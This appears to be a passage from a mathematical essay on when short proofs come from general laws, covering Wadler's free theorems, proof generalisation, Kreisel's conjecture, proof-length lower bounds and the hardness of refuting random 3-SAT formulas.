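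Wadler (1989), in *Theorems for free!*, showed that one can read off a theorem about a function from its type alone. Suppose that r takes a list of elements of any type X and returns a list of elements of the same type. Let a be any function from a type A to a type B, and let a* be the function that applies a to each element of a list. Then for every list xs with elements from A,

a*(r(xs)) = r(a*(xs)).

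If r reverses lists and a turns letters into their character codes, the list 'a', 'b', 'c' becomes 99, 98, 97 whether we reverse it before or after converting the letters. This is because r has no operations it could apply to elements of an unknown type. It can only rearrange, repeat or drop them, so relabeling them before or after gives the same result.

1. Choose any relation between the elements of A and the elements of B.
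2. Count two lists as related if they have the same length and the elements in matching places are related.
3. By the abstraction theorem, r takes related lists to related lists, whatever relation we chose.
4. Choose the relation "y = a(x)". Then xs and a*(xs) are related, so r(xs) and r(a*(xs)) are related too, which means that r(a*(xs)) = a*(r(xs)).

A function that keeps only the odd numbers in a list does not satisfy this equation. From 1, 2, 3 it keeps 1 and 3, and adding one to each gives 2 and 4. If we add one first, we get 2, 3, 4, and the function keeps only 3. As Wadler explains of a similar function, this is not a counterexample, because the function works only on lists of numbers and so has the wrong type.

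Wadler's theorem applies to any program r with the type "list of X to list of X", and a compiler checks the type by reading through the program. The code of r can be as complicated as we like. It could include a table that reorders every list of 1,000 elements by the same randomly chosen permutation, which takes about 8,500 bits to specify, and the equation would follow as easily as it does for reversal.

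The equation also makes testing far more informative. In an example from *Theorems for free for the unenlightened*, a function of this type turns "schooled" into "shoe", so it must turn "SCHOOLED" into "SHOE". Testing such a function on one list of eight different elements shows which positions it selects and in what order, which determines its output on every eight-element list, whatever the type of the elements.

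These guarantees depend on what the language allows programs to do with an element of unknown type. Wadler considers adding a test for whether two elements of any type are equal. A function could then remove repetitions from a list while keeping the type "list of X to list of X". If a sends both 1 and 2 to 0, removing repetitions from the list 1, 2 and then applying a gives 0, 0, but applying a first and then removing repetitions gives a single 0, so the equation fails. Unlimited recursion causes a milder problem, which is that the equation holds in general only if a gives an undefined result for an undefined input.

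### When one case determines all the others

In *The Genericity Theorem and the Notion of Parametricity in the Polymorphic λ-calculus*, Longo, Milsted and Soloviev (1992) proved an even stronger kind of uniformity for system F. Jean-Yves Girard and Reynolds independently invented this small formal language, in which a function can take a type as its input. By the genericity theorem, if two such functions have the same type and give equal outputs for one input type, then they are the same function and agree for every input type. In *About parametricity*, Longo and colleagues announced it as "a one line theorem (requiring a 20 page proof)".

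Girard showed in 1971 that no function in system F can give 1 when its input is some chosen type and 0 when it is any other type. Adding such a function would allow computations that never end, whereas every computation in system F ends. Longo and colleagues turned this result into an axiom they call Axiom C: if the type of a function's output does not depend on the input type, the output doesn't depend on it either. "Equal" in the theorem means provably equal in system F with Axiom C.

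The theorem fails without Axiom C. Let f be an unknown function from types to, for example, numbers, and let g be the function that always returns f's output for one particular type T. Both give the same output for T. System F alone cannot prove that they agree for other types, but Axiom C is the assumption that they do. Adding Axiom C gives the weakest extension of system F by equations for which the theorem holds.

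Longo later applied the theorem to proofs. In system F one can read types as propositions and programs as proofs, so a proof of "every proposition X has property P" is a function that turns any proposition into a proof that it has P. Suppose that we have only a proof for one particular proposition T. Is it a prototype, so that the same proof would work for all propositions? Longo gives a procedure that always finds the answer:

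1. Simplify the proof as far as possible.
2. Find the k places where T occurs in it.
3. Try all 2ᵏ ways of replacing some of these occurrences, or none, by a variable.
4. Check whether any of the results is a valid proof of the statement with the variable in place of T.

If a proof of one instance is a prototype for the general statement, we can generalise it to cover every instance. By the genericity theorem, every such prototype leads to the same general proof. Some proofs are not prototypes. For example, a proof of one true proposition cannot be a prototype for "every proposition is true", because that statement is false.

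The theorem covers only inputs that are types. It is false for numbers, because two functions that agree at one number may differ at another. For example, x² and x³ agree at 0 and 1 but not at 2. Longo calls this fortunate, because a language in which no function could depend on a number would compute very little. A proof about n is therefore general only if it does not use n's digits.

### What a general law cannot prove

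A general law that uses only condition D can prove property P of an object only if every object that meets D also has P. Strict dominance implies that the determinant of our random matrix is not zero, but it doesn't settle whether the determinant is divisible by 3, because it is for some strictly dominant matrices and not for others. To find out, we have to use the entries, for instance by elimination modulo 3, which takes several hundred million operations. The law reduces the matrix's 7.6 million bits to 1,000 inequalities, so it can't prove a property that depends on anything else about the entries. A different kind of proof might still be short, since we haven't shown that every short proof of a complicated statement comes from a general law.

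An object can also have the property without meeting the condition. If we draw the diagonal entries from the same range as all the others, each row has one entry of at most 99 on the diagonal and 999 others that add up to about 50,000. The matrix is almost certainly invertible, but it is far from dominant, so the law does not apply and we have to check by elimination.

Mathematicians can use a law with a weaker condition, though it is more complicated to check. Higham's example has 2 in every place on the diagonal, −1 in the places directly beside it, and 0 elsewhere. In all rows except the first and the last, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the sizes of the others, so strict dominance fails. A second law still proves that the matrix is invertible. It allows such ties if at least one row is strictly dominant and the equations are linked in a certain way, which we must also check. If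 we change the 2 in the first row to a 1, the matrix remains invertible because the last row is still strictly dominant. If we then change the 2 in the last row to a 1 as well, which in a matrix with 1,000 rows is one entry out of a million, every row adds up to zero and the matrix is no longer invertible.

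## Does a short proof of a complicated statement always come from a general law?

Some short proofs seem to rest on lucky features of particular numbers, with no general law behind them. Pierre de Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. The first five, for n from 0 to 4, are prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides the sixth, which is 2³² + 1 = 4,294,967,297. We can prove this without a long division by using two coincidences:

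641 = 1 + 5·2⁷

641 − 5⁴ = 2⁴

Let a = 2⁷ and b = 5. Then 641 is 1 + ab, and 2⁴ is 1 + ab − b⁴. Since 2³² = 2⁴·2²⁸ = 2⁴·a⁴, we get

2³² + 1 = (1 + ab − b⁴)a⁴ + 1

= (1 + ab)a⁴ + (1 − a⁴b⁴)

= (1 + ab)(a⁴ + (1 − ab)(1 + a²b²)),

and 1 + ab is 641. Sauras-Altuzarra (2020), in *Some Arithmetical Problems That Are Obtained by Analyzing Proofs and Infinite Graphs*, collects six proofs of Euler's result and credits this one to Bennet.

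The calculation doesn't use the values of a and b after its first line, so it proves that 1 + ab divides (1 + ab − b⁴)a⁴ + 1 for all integers a and b. With a = 10 and b = 2, for example, 21 divides 50,001. If a and b are random numbers with a million digits each, the statement contains about 6.6 million bits of information, and the same few lines prove it. Euler's case is lucky only in that 1 + ab − b⁴ is a power of two, which makes the result a Fermat number.

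Another proof of the same fact is the multiplication 641 × 6,700,417 = 4,294,967,297. It is just as convincing, but the only law we can get from it is that x divides xy, and to use that law on another number we would have to find and multiply its factors. Whether a result comes from a general law therefore depends on the proof.

### Reading a law off a proof

Baaz (1999), in *Note on the generalization of calculations*, turned this kind of observation into a method. The idea is to keep the steps of a proof, forget the particular numbers, and ask what is the most that the same steps could prove. Sauras-Altuzarra demonstrates it on a proof by Bennet and Kraïtchik, which has three inferences:

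1. 641 divides 5⁴ + 2⁴, so it divides 5⁴·2²⁸ + 2³².
2. Therefore it divides (5⁴·2²⁸ − 1) + (2³² + 1), which is the same number.
3. It also divides 5⁴·2²⁸ − 1, so it divides 2³² + 1.

(The third inference uses the fact that 5·2⁷ is 640, one less than 641, so its fourth power leaves a remainder of 1.)

For each inference, we write down the rule that makes it valid, with fresh letters every time:

| Inference | Rule |
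| --- | --- |
| 1 | If m divides p + q, then m divides pr + qr |
| 2 | If m divides t + u, then m divides (t − v) + (u + v) |
| 3 | If m divides w + z and m divides w, then m divides z |

The conclusion of each inference has to be a premise of the next. So t + u must match pr + qr, which makes t = pr and u = qr. In the same way, w must be pr − v and z must be qr + v. What remains is a law with five letters:

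If m divides p + q and m divides pr − v, then m divides qr + v.

The original proof is the case m = 641, p = 5⁴, q = 2⁴, r = 2²⁸ and v = 1.

This conditional law also helps with numbers unrelated to 641. The number 2,424,833, which is 1184·2¹¹ + 1, divides the Fermat number 2⁵¹² + 1. To prove this with the law, let p = 1184²⁴, q = 2²⁴⁸, r = 2²⁶⁴ and v = 1. Then pr is the 24th power of 1184·2¹¹, which is one less than 2,424,833, so the second condition holds automatically. We only have to check that 2,424,833 divides 1184²⁴ + 2²⁴⁸. Sauras-Altuzarra (2024) points out in *From Logic to Discrete Geometry via Lattices* that this sum has 75 digits, while 2⁵¹² + 1 has 155.

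Different proofs of the same fact lead to different laws. From a proof by Kraïtchik, Baaz obtained a law for powers of two that amounts to replacing both fourth powers in the opening calculation with any even power:

1 + ab divides (1 + ab − b²ˣ)a²ˣ + 1.

Broda's proof relies on 641 being prime, so the law drawn from it applies only to primes. A single proof can lead to more than one law, because the same number can be written in several ways. Sauras-Altuzarra observes that a power can match either another power or a product, since 2³² is also 2⁴·2²⁸, and the choice affects the resulting law.

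Baaz's method also gives a way to judge examples. A good example is one whose proof generalises, under the method, to the law we had in mind or to something close to it. Sauras-Altuzarra quotes the mathematician Doron Zeilberger on how to teach that the order of addition doesn't matter. Zeilberger considers 0 + 4 = 4 + 0 a bad example because it also illustrates that adding zero changes nothing, and 1 + 1 = 1 + 1 a bad one because it illustrates that everything equals itself. The equation 2 + 1 = 1 + 2 is a good example because its proof is typical of the general case.

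### Fitting formulas to a skeleton

For propositional logic, we can make the method exact. The *proof skeleton* records which axiom schema or rule each step uses and leaves out the formulas. Matching up the formulas is a *unification* problem, in which we are given pairs of expressions with placeholders and look for a substitution that makes the two expressions in each pair identical. Krajíček and Pudlák note that a simple algorithm solves this problem. If a solution exists, the algorithm finds a most general one, from which every other solution follows by further substitution.

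Santos and Kahle (2021), in *k-Provability in PA*, work through a short example, the proof of A → A from the previous section. The proof's skeleton uses the schema P → (Q → P) twice, the schema (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R)) once, and modus ponens twice. Now suppose we know only the skeleton.

1. The first use of modus ponens needs P → (Q → R) to be an instance of the short schema. That forces R to be P, and we get (P → Q) → (P → P).
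2. The second use needs P → Q to be an instance of the short schema too. That forces Q to have the form B → P, for some formula B.
3. Modus ponens then gives P → P.

Every proof with this skeleton therefore proves a formula of the form P → P. B can be any formula because no condition applies to it, which is why we could replace five of the copies of A in the original proof with any other formula.

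Some skeletons fit no formulas. For example, the conditions may require P and P → Q to be the same formula, which is impossible because no formula is a proper part of itself.

### Counting skeletons

Suppose that a propositional system has r axiom schemas and modus ponens as its only rule. In a proof with k steps, each line is an instance of one of the r schemas or follows from two earlier lines, so there are at most r + k² possibilities for each line and

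(r + k²)ᵏ

possible skeletons. The usual system for "if ... then" and "not" has three schemas. For proofs of five lines, an exact count gives 3 × 4 × 7 × 12 × 19 = 19,152 skeletons, many of which fit no formulas. Each of the others has one most general conclusion. So all the infinitely many theorems with five-line proofs are instances of fewer than 20,000 schemas.

This also limits how much information a skeleton can contribute to a theorem. Writing down a skeleton takes at most k·log₂(r + k²) bits, and a fixed program can compute the most general conclusion from it. Up to a constant,

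information of the theorem ≤ k·log₂(r + k²) + information of the formulas substituted.

For k = 500 and r = 3, the skeleton accounts for at most about 9,000 bits. If a theorem with a 500-step proof carries 3.3 million bits, nearly all of them must be in the formulas we substitute for the placeholders. The same 500 steps, with the placeholders left in, prove the general law. So in propositional logic, a complicated theorem with a proof of few steps always comes from a general law. If a theorem carries 3.3 million bits and we substitute only single letters for the placeholders, the proof needs about 100,000 steps or more.

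The general law can be far longer than the number of steps suggests, because unification may nest formulas inside one another at every step. Krajíček proved that for each system there is a constant c such that every k-step proof is an instance of a general proof in which formulas are nested at most ck deep. Such a formula can still have exponentially many symbols, but it contains little information because it can be computed from the skeleton.

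The counting argument concerns the number of steps, and a proof with many steps can be easy to check without having a useful law behind it. For example, finding the remainder when we divide RAND's million-digit number by 7 takes a million trivial steps of long division, each of which combines the remainder so far with the next digit. There are 70 combinations of a remainder and a digit, and a skeleton that records which one occurs at each step contains every digit of the number. If we keep that skeleton and generalise the rest, we get a law that applies only to that number. The correctness of long division is also a general law, but to apply it we have to go through all the digits.

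### Kreisel's conjecture

Krajíček's theorem also holds for Peano arithmetic and set theory, but it controls only the logical form of the formulas, down to the equations they contain, and not the terms inside those equations. The instances A(n) of a fixed formula A(x), for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, differ only in one term, the numeral for n. Could a proof with few steps use particular features of n?

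The logician Georg Kreisel conjectured a precise version of the answer no:

*Suppose there is a fixed number c such that Peano arithmetic proves A(n) in at most c steps for every n. Then Peano arithmetic also proves that A(x) holds for every x.*

Harvey Friedman included the conjecture in a 1975 list of 102 open problems in logic. The converse is trivial, since proving each instance takes only two more steps than proving the general law.

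The fixed limit c is essential. Suppose all possible proofs are numbered, and let A(x) mean "x is not the number of a proof that 0 = 1". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it proves every instance A(n), because a step-by-step check of proof number n shows that it contains a mistake or ends in something other than 0 = 1. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement, which expresses its consistency. If Kreisel's conjecture is true, the number of steps in the proofs of these instances must grow without limit.

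A theory can prove every instance of a general law, with proofs that grow only slowly, even when it cannot prove the law itself. The Paris–Harrington principle is a true statement about colourings of finite sets that Peano arithmetic cannot prove, although it proves each individual case. For one family of cases, Krajíček found proofs whose number of steps grows at most linearly. *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* (2016) compares this result with bounds for weaker theories.

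Limiting the size of the proofs instead of the number of steps does not guarantee a provable general law either. *Variants of Kreisel's Conjecture on a New Notion of Provability* considers a computable size limit h, which may depend on the statement. Every instance A(n) can have a proof within its limit even when the theory cannot prove the general law. The example is again the claim that n is not a proof of a contradiction.

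### Why numerals are harder than formulas

In propositional logic, a skeleton only requires pairs of formulas to be identical. Arithmetic also has the schema "if P(x) for every x, then P(t)", which requires one formula to be the result of substituting t for x in another, where both P and t may be unknown. Suppose P(t) must be 0 + 0 = 0. If t is 0, each of the three zeros may or may not have come from x, which gives eight possible patterns, including x + 0 = 0 and x + x = x. If t is 0 + 0, the pattern could also be x = 0. None of these nine patterns can produce all the others, so there is no most general solution.

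Problems of this type are called *second-order unification*, and Warren Goldfarb proved in 1981 that no algorithm solves all of them. Goldfarb's proof used complicated terms, but Krajíček and Pudlák showed that numerals are enough. For any set of numbers that a program can list, they constructed a unification problem that has a solution for the numeral of n exactly when n is in the set. They used this to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every formula and skeleton, whether the formula has a proof with that skeleton.

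Their result also shows that we can't always turn a proof with few steps into one with few symbols by keeping its skeleton and replacing enormous terms with small ones. No computable function limits how large the terms have to be, so we may need to change the proof's structure to make it small.

The difficulty comes from lemmas, which are general statements that a proof establishes in order to use later. In a proof without them, all the conditions are of the ordinary kind, and William Farmer showed that an algorithm can then decide whether a formula has such a proof with k lines. Krajíček and Pudlák showed that the smallest such proof of a statement with m symbols has at most k³m² symbols, provided that k and m are large enough and no function symbol takes more than one argument. When a proof does use lemmas, they first remove the lemmas, and the resulting bound is a tower of exponentials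 whose height grows with k + m.

### A proof that exploits the numeral

Hrubeš (2008) explains in *Kreisel's Conjecture with minimality principle* that a proof of a few steps about a very large n can sometimes benefit from the structure of n, contrary to the intuition behind Kreisel's conjecture. For example, Peano arithmetic, in its usual form, can prove of every even number that it is even, within a fixed number of steps.

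Let sᵐ(x) be x with m successor signs in front of it, so that sᵐ(0) is the numeral for m. We prove by induction that x + sᵐ(0) = sᵐ(x) for every x.

1. For x = 0, the equation is 0 + sᵐ(0) = sᵐ(0), an instance of the law 0 + y = y.
2. Suppose the equation holds for x. Then s(x) + sᵐ(0) = s(x + sᵐ(0)) = s(sᵐ(x)).
3. But s(sᵐ(x)) and sᵐ(s(x)) are the same text, namely m + 1 successor signs followed by x. So the equation also holds for s(x).
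4. Substitute sᵐ(0) for x. The right-hand side becomes the numeral for 2m, so 2m is the sum of two equal numbers.

The number of steps does not depend on m, although the lines get longer as m grows. Using a numeral helps in step 3, where two terms are written the same way and so can be identified without an argument. Each m needs its own instance of the induction schema, with m successor signs.

This doesn't refute Kreisel's conjecture, which requires all numbers to satisfy A(x), because only half of them are even, but it suggests how a refutation might work. If we substitute sⁿ(0) for x, the proof above also adds any two numerals in a fixed number of steps. Suppose some version of arithmetic could also multiply any two numerals in a fixed number of steps. By a theorem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970, for any property of numbers that a program can check, there are two polynomials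 p and q such that n has the property exactly when p(n, y₁, ..., yⱼ) = q(n, y₁, ..., yⱼ) for some whole numbers y₁, ..., yⱼ. One such property is "n is not the number of a proof that 0 = 1".

1. Every n has this property, so for every n there are suitable numbers y₁, ..., yⱼ.
2. To prove that they are suitable, we evaluate the two polynomials. The number of additions and multiplications is the same for every n, so the number of steps has a fixed limit.
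3. If the conjecture held, the theory would prove that every number has the property, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's theorem excludes this, so the conjecture fails.

Nobody had found such proofs for multiplication in ordinary Peano arithmetic by the time of Hrubeš's paper, since they would have settled the conjecture. But small changes to the language can make such proofs possible. *Theories very close to PA where Kreisel's Conjecture is false* (Hrubeš 2007) gives four examples. One adds a symbol for subtraction, with the axiom that x − y is 0 when y is larger than x. Another adds a function symbol q and assumes nothing about it. Neither change makes any new statement about addition and multiplication provable, but both allow more kinds of terms in proofs. Hrubeš's later paper notes that with enough such terms, a theory can prove within a fixed number of steps that any given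 square number is a square, just as the usual version can for even numbers.

### Where the conjecture holds

The conjecture is true when there are fewer function symbols. Hrubeš credits Parikh (1973) and Tohru Miyatake (1980) with proving it for a version of Peano arithmetic in which successor and addition are function symbols but multiplication is a relation. Instead of xy = z, one writes "x, y and z stand in the product relation". This version has the same theorems about numbers, but its terms cannot contain products. In the simplest case, where successor is the only function symbol, every term is a row of successor signs followed by 0 or a variable. Fitting such terms together gives equations about the lengths of the rows, and these equations involve only addition.

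Hrubeš's positive result of 2008 changes the axioms but keeps the function symbols. It replaces induction with the *minimality principle*, which states that if some number has a property, there is a smallest number that has it. The two principles prove the same theorems, but the proofs can differ in their number of steps. If we try to repeat the proof about even numbers, we have to get from x = s(z) to sᵐ(x) = sᵐ(s(z)). This takes m steps in Hrubeš's version, because its axiom lets us add only one successor sign to both sides at a time. The usual version has a schema that covers any term at once.

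For this theory, Hrubeš proves more than Kreisel conjectured. If infinitely many instances of A(x) have proofs with at most c steps, then the theory proves A(x) for all x from some point on. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Replace each term in the proof of an instance with an unknown, and record the equations that the steps of the proof impose on these unknowns.
2. Proofs with at most c steps give rise to only finitely many systems of equations. Two different numbers, n and m, must therefore share the same system.
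3. Since both n and m satisfy the equations, the equations don't determine the number. They only require it to be the k-th successor of something unrestricted, where k is no larger than n or m.
4. The unrestricted part can have any value, so A(x) holds for every sufficiently large x.

The last step has to work even in nonstandard models, structures that satisfy the axioms but contain extra, infinitely large numbers. Hrubeš therefore carries out the argument inside an arbitrary model, which shows that the theory proves the general statement. If all the instances have proofs, the theory also proves the finitely many remaining cases. Matthias Baaz and Pavel Pudlák had proved a weaker result in 1993, for a minimality principle restricted to simple formulas.

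The table compares the versions of Peano arithmetic, all of which can express the same facts about addition and multiplication.

| Version | Kreisel's conjecture |
| --- | --- |
| Induction, with successor and addition as function symbols | True |
| Induction, with successor, addition and multiplication as function symbols | Open in 2021 |
| The same with subtraction added | False |
| The same with an unspecified function q added | False |
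| Minimality principle, with any finite number of function symbols | True |

The second row is the usual formulation. Krajíček and Pudlák mentioned in 1988 that Baaz had announced a full proof of the conjecture, but twenty years later Hrubeš described this case as open, and Santos and Kahle still called the conjecture open in 2021. *Variants of Kreisel's Conjecture* refers to several reasons to think the conjecture is false.

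Santos and Kahle study the related problem of deciding whether a formula has a proof with at most k steps. For some values of k, unification produces a finite list of schemas that covers every theorem with such a proof, as it does in propositional logic. One can then check whether the formula is an instance of any schema on the list. For the usual formulation, it is also an open problem whether an algorithm exists for every k.

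Whether a short proof of a complicated statement always comes from a general law therefore depends on the logic and on what we count as short. In propositional logic, a proof with few steps always comes from a general law. In arithmetic, a proof with few steps has a general logical form, but its terms may depend on the particular number in ways that a single law about all numbers can't capture. The evenness proofs share a pattern, but its placeholder stands for a row of successor signs, and the pattern covers only numerals that split into two equal halves.

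### Generalising proofs by machine

Programs have been extracting general laws from single examples for decades. In 1986 Tom Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli described *explanation-based generalization*. In one of their examples, a program receives a description of a box on a small table, together with rules about weight, and proves that the box can safely be put there because it is lighter than the table. The program then drops the facts that the proof doesn't use, such as the box's colour and owner, and replaces its volume and density with variables. The result is a conditional law that applies to any object lighter than the table.

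Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers (2025), in *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements*, present an algorithm that generalizes formal proofs in Lean. It improves on earlier work by Olivier Pons mainly in how it handles constants that occur repeatedly or depend on one another, and in how it turns facts that a proof relies on into hypotheses of the general theorem.

Bennet's proof about 641 contains both kinds of constants. The exponents in 2⁴ and 5⁴ are unrelated, and a program that replaced both 4s with the same variable would get an unnecessarily narrow law. The numbers 641, 5 and 2⁷ are related, because the calculation works only if the first is one more than the product of the other two. A program that replaced them with three independent variables would get a false result, so it has to replace 641 with 1 + ab or add the equation as a hypothesis.

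A generalised theorem reduces the total amount of proof only if people or programs then use it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured this reuse in Mathlib, which human mathematicians wrote, and in 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics. For each proof, Aryal estimated how much shorter it could be if every repeated piece were proved once and then reused, and what share of that saving the proof achieved. The share was 73% in Mathlib and 31% in OpenAI's proofs.

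Some of this difference comes from automated tactics, which generate long stretches of proof. Among proofs that use no automation, the shares were 86% and 55%, and the proofs in the two collections could be compressed by about the same amount. OpenAI's proofs also contained many intermediate results that did not reduce proof size. Removing the intermediate results would have made 40% of OpenAI's proofs smaller, compared with 13% of those in Mathlib.

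## Which true statements have no cheap proof?

A general law makes its instances easy to prove, however much information they contain. Other true statements have only proofs that are enormously longer than the statements, and some, such as C(n) > 7,000, have no proof at all. Among statements that have proofs, all four combinations of low or high information and short or long proofs occur.

| | Cheap proof | Costly proof |
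| --- | --- | --- |
| Little information | 2 + 1 = 1 + 2 | "Peano arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 with 10¹⁰⁰ symbols or fewer", if we prove it in Peano arithmetic |
| Much information | n + 1 = 1 + n, with RAND's n | "No values of the variables satisfy this long random formula", if we prove it by resolution |

The two statements with easy proofs both follow from the law that x + 1 = 1 + x. The other two are hard to prove for different reasons, and how hard each one is depends on the proof system we use.

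### A short statement about long proofs

Let T be a consistent theory such as Peano arithmetic, and let Con(m) be the statement "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with m symbols or fewer". Con(m) is short, because m takes only about log₂ m binary digits (333 for m = 10¹⁰⁰) and the rest of the statement has a fixed length. T can prove Con(m) by checking every text of up to m symbols, but there are exponentially many in m. In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether T has much shorter proofs, and showed that every proof of Con(m) in T has at least mᵉ symbols, where e is a positive number that depends on T (Pudlák 2016, *Incompleteness in the finite domain*).

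The argument adapts Gödel's proof of the incompleteness theorem:

1. Construct a sentence D that means "T has no proof of D with k symbols or fewer".
2. Suppose that T does have such a proof. Then D is false, and T can show this by checking the proof line by line. T therefore proves both D and "not D", and the resulting contradiction takes at most kᶜ symbols, for some fixed c.
3. Since T is consistent, there is no such proof. So D is true, and every proof of D has more than k symbols.
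4. T can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself, which gives a short derivation of D from Con(kᶜ).
5. A proof of Con(kᶜ) with far fewer than k symbols would therefore give a proof of D with fewer than k, which is impossible. With m = kᶜ, the proof of Con(m) needs roughly m to the power 1/c.

Pudlák improved the bound to a constant times m/(log m)² for a proof system in which one can name an object after proving that it exists. For m = 10¹⁰⁰, this is about 10⁹⁵ symbols, ignoring the constant.

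The answer to Friedman's question is yes for Peano arithmetic and ZFC, which prove Con(m) in a number of symbols polynomial in m. A proof with m symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and the theory can define truth for those, though not for all its own formulas. It can then prove that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, so 0 = 1, which is not true, can't be the last line of such a proof. The resulting proofs of Con(m) are far shorter than the search through all texts, but still exponentially longer than Con(m) itself.

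Set theory proves the general law that Peano arithmetic has no proof of 0 = 1 of any length. Each Con(m) is an instance of this law and takes only about log m more symbols to prove, so for m = 10¹⁰⁰ the added lines fit on a page or two. Pudlák points out that this gives another derivation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T could prove the general law about itself, it would also have proofs of Con(m) with about log m symbols, which for large m is below the lower bound of mᵉ.

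### Speed-up

A new axiom can shorten proofs of statements that were already provable, and there is no computable limit on how much. Gödel announced the first result of this kind in 1936, for logics that allow sets of numbers, sets of such sets, and so on. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later gave a simple argument that applies to any new axiom A that T cannot prove:

1. Suppose there were a computable function f such that any theorem of T with a proof of k symbols from T and A also had a proof of at most f(k) symbols from T alone.
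2. Take any sentence B. With A as an axiom, "A or B" has a proof that is hardly longer than the sentence itself.
3. If T proves "A or B" at all, its shortest proof would then be below a limit that we can compute. A program could check all texts up to that limit and find out whether T proves it.
4. T proves "A or B" exactly when B follows from T together with "not A". The program could therefore decide what follows from T and "not A".
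5. Since T doesn't prove A, adding "not A" to T gives a consistent theory. No program can decide what follows from a consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic, so there is no such f.

The sentences in this argument are artificial, but the Paris–Harrington principle gives more natural ones. Suppose we colour each n-element subset of the numbers from 0 to N − 1 with one of k colours. A set of these numbers is *homogeneous* if all its n-element subsets have the same colour, and *large* if it has at least as many elements as its smallest member. The principle is that for all k, m and n there is an N such that every colouring has a large homogeneous set with at least m elements.

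An instance with particular values of k, m and n takes very few symbols to write. Even very weak theories prove it, because they can verify a suitable N by checking every colouring. But the smallest suitable N grows faster with n than any function that Peano arithmetic can prove is defined for every input.

*Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle* shows that proof length depends heavily on the strength of the axioms. If we allow induction for formulas with up to n − 1 alternating blocks of "there is" and "for all", the case of n-element sets has a natural and fairly short proof. If we allow only n − 2 blocks, and choose the number of colours suitably, the shortest proofs grow about as fast as N does. This is because we can compute a suitable N from any proof that one exists, and the strength of the axioms limits how much larger than the proof that N can be, so an enormous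 N requires an enormous proof.

This result holds only for sufficiently large n, which may be too large to matter in practice. Friedman found a concrete example, a statement that a number with a certain property exists. Every proof of it in one theory far stronger than Peano arithmetic has at least 2₁₀₀₀ symbols, where 2₁₀₀₀ is the number we get by starting from 1 and replacing x with 2ˣ a thousand times.

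### Random formulas

A problem called 3-SAT provides examples of statements that contain a lot of information and have long proofs. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "x or not y or z", each with three variables, some of which may be negated. The formula is *satisfiable* if we can choose true or false for each variable so that every clause has at least one true term.

Suppose we draw 6,000 clauses at random on 1,000 variables. The result carries about 180,000 bits of information. Any particular choice of values makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so the expected number of choices that satisfy all the clauses is

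2¹⁰⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁵⁶.

The formula is therefore almost certainly unsatisfiable. But as with incompressible strings, counting shows that nearly all such formulas are unsatisfiable without proving it for any particular one.

*Resolution* is a simple proof system for showing that a formula is unsatisfiable, and many practical solvers rely on it. Its one rule infers "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x", and a proof is complete when it derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that for random formulas with n variables and cn clauses, where c is a large enough constant, the shortest such proof almost always has exponential length. *Revisiting average case complexity of multilevel syllogistic* (2026) contains a version of the theorem verified in the proof checker Lean. This version gives a lower bound of (1 + ε)ⁿ on proof length,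 for some positive ε, and requires a density of 5.6 clauses per variable for 3-SAT.

*Metamathematics of Resolution Lower Bounds* (2024) sets out the proof, which goes roughly like this:

1. In a random formula, small groups of clauses overlap very little. For some constant a, every group of up to an clauses has at least half as many variables that occur only once in the group as it has clauses.
2. Each such group is satisfiable, because we can use a variable that occurs only once to make its clause true, set that clause aside, and continue with the rest. Any contradiction therefore involves more than an clauses.
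3. For each clause in a resolution proof, count how many of the original clauses we need to imply it. The count is 1 at the start and more than an at the end, and a resolution step can at most add the counts of two clauses. So somewhere in the proof there is a clause with a count between an/2 and an.
4. Take a smallest group of original clauses that implies this clause. Every variable that occurs only once in the group must also occur in the implied clause, which therefore has at least an/4 variables.
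5. Now fix the values of some randomly chosen variables. If the proof had fewer than (1 + ε)ⁿ clauses, we could do this in a way that eliminates all its very long clauses. But the formula that remains still needs long clauses, by the same argument as before.

The contradiction thus involves so many of the formula's clauses that a resolution proof has to keep track of a large part of the formula at once. *Random CNFs are Hard for Cutting Planes* (2017) proves a similar result for cutting planes, a proof system that uses linear inequalities, but for random formulas with longer clauses.

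### Certificates for denser formulas

Adding clauses makes a formula longer but can shorten the proof that it is unsatisfiable. Uriel Feige, Jeong Han Kim and Eran Ofek showed that random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and about n¹·⁴ clauses almost always have short certificates of unsatisfiability.

Each variable occurs about equally often with and without "not", so any choice of values makes about half of the 3m entries true. A calculation with the eigenvalues of a matrix shows that at most about three quarters of the clauses contain both true and false entries. If all the clauses are satisfied, the remaining quarter must have three true entries each. These account for 3m/4 of the 3m/2 true entries, which leaves 3m/4 for the other 3m/4 clauses, or one each. So nearly every clause has an odd number of true entries.

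The second part of the certificate rules this out. "An odd number of these entries are true" is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2. If every variable occurs an even number of times in a group of clauses, adding their equations cancels all the variables, and for about half of such groups the result is 0 = 1. Each group that gives 0 = 1 must contain an exception, a clause with exactly two true entries. The certificate lists so many of these groups, with so little overlap, that there would have to be more exceptions than the first part allows.

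Every formula with such a certificate is unsatisfiable. This is a conditional law, and the certificate makes its condition easy to check. Müller and Tzameret (2011), in *Short Propositional Refutations for Dense Random 3CNF Formulas*, carried the argument over to propositional logic. They obtained polynomial-length proofs in a system that can count, although each formula contains as much random information as its length allows.

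The known method for finding a certificate takes time 2 to the power of about n⁰·² log n, which grows faster than any polynomial. The table shows how this changes with the number of clauses.

| Number of clauses | Proofs that a random 3-SAT formula is unsatisfiable |
| --- | --- |
| cn, for a large enough constant c | Exponentially long in resolution |
| About n¹·⁴ | Short certificates exist, but no known algorithm finds them in polynomial time |
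| A constant times n¹·⁵ | A polynomial-time algorithm finds a proof |
| More than (2/3)n² | A very simple algorithm finds a proof |

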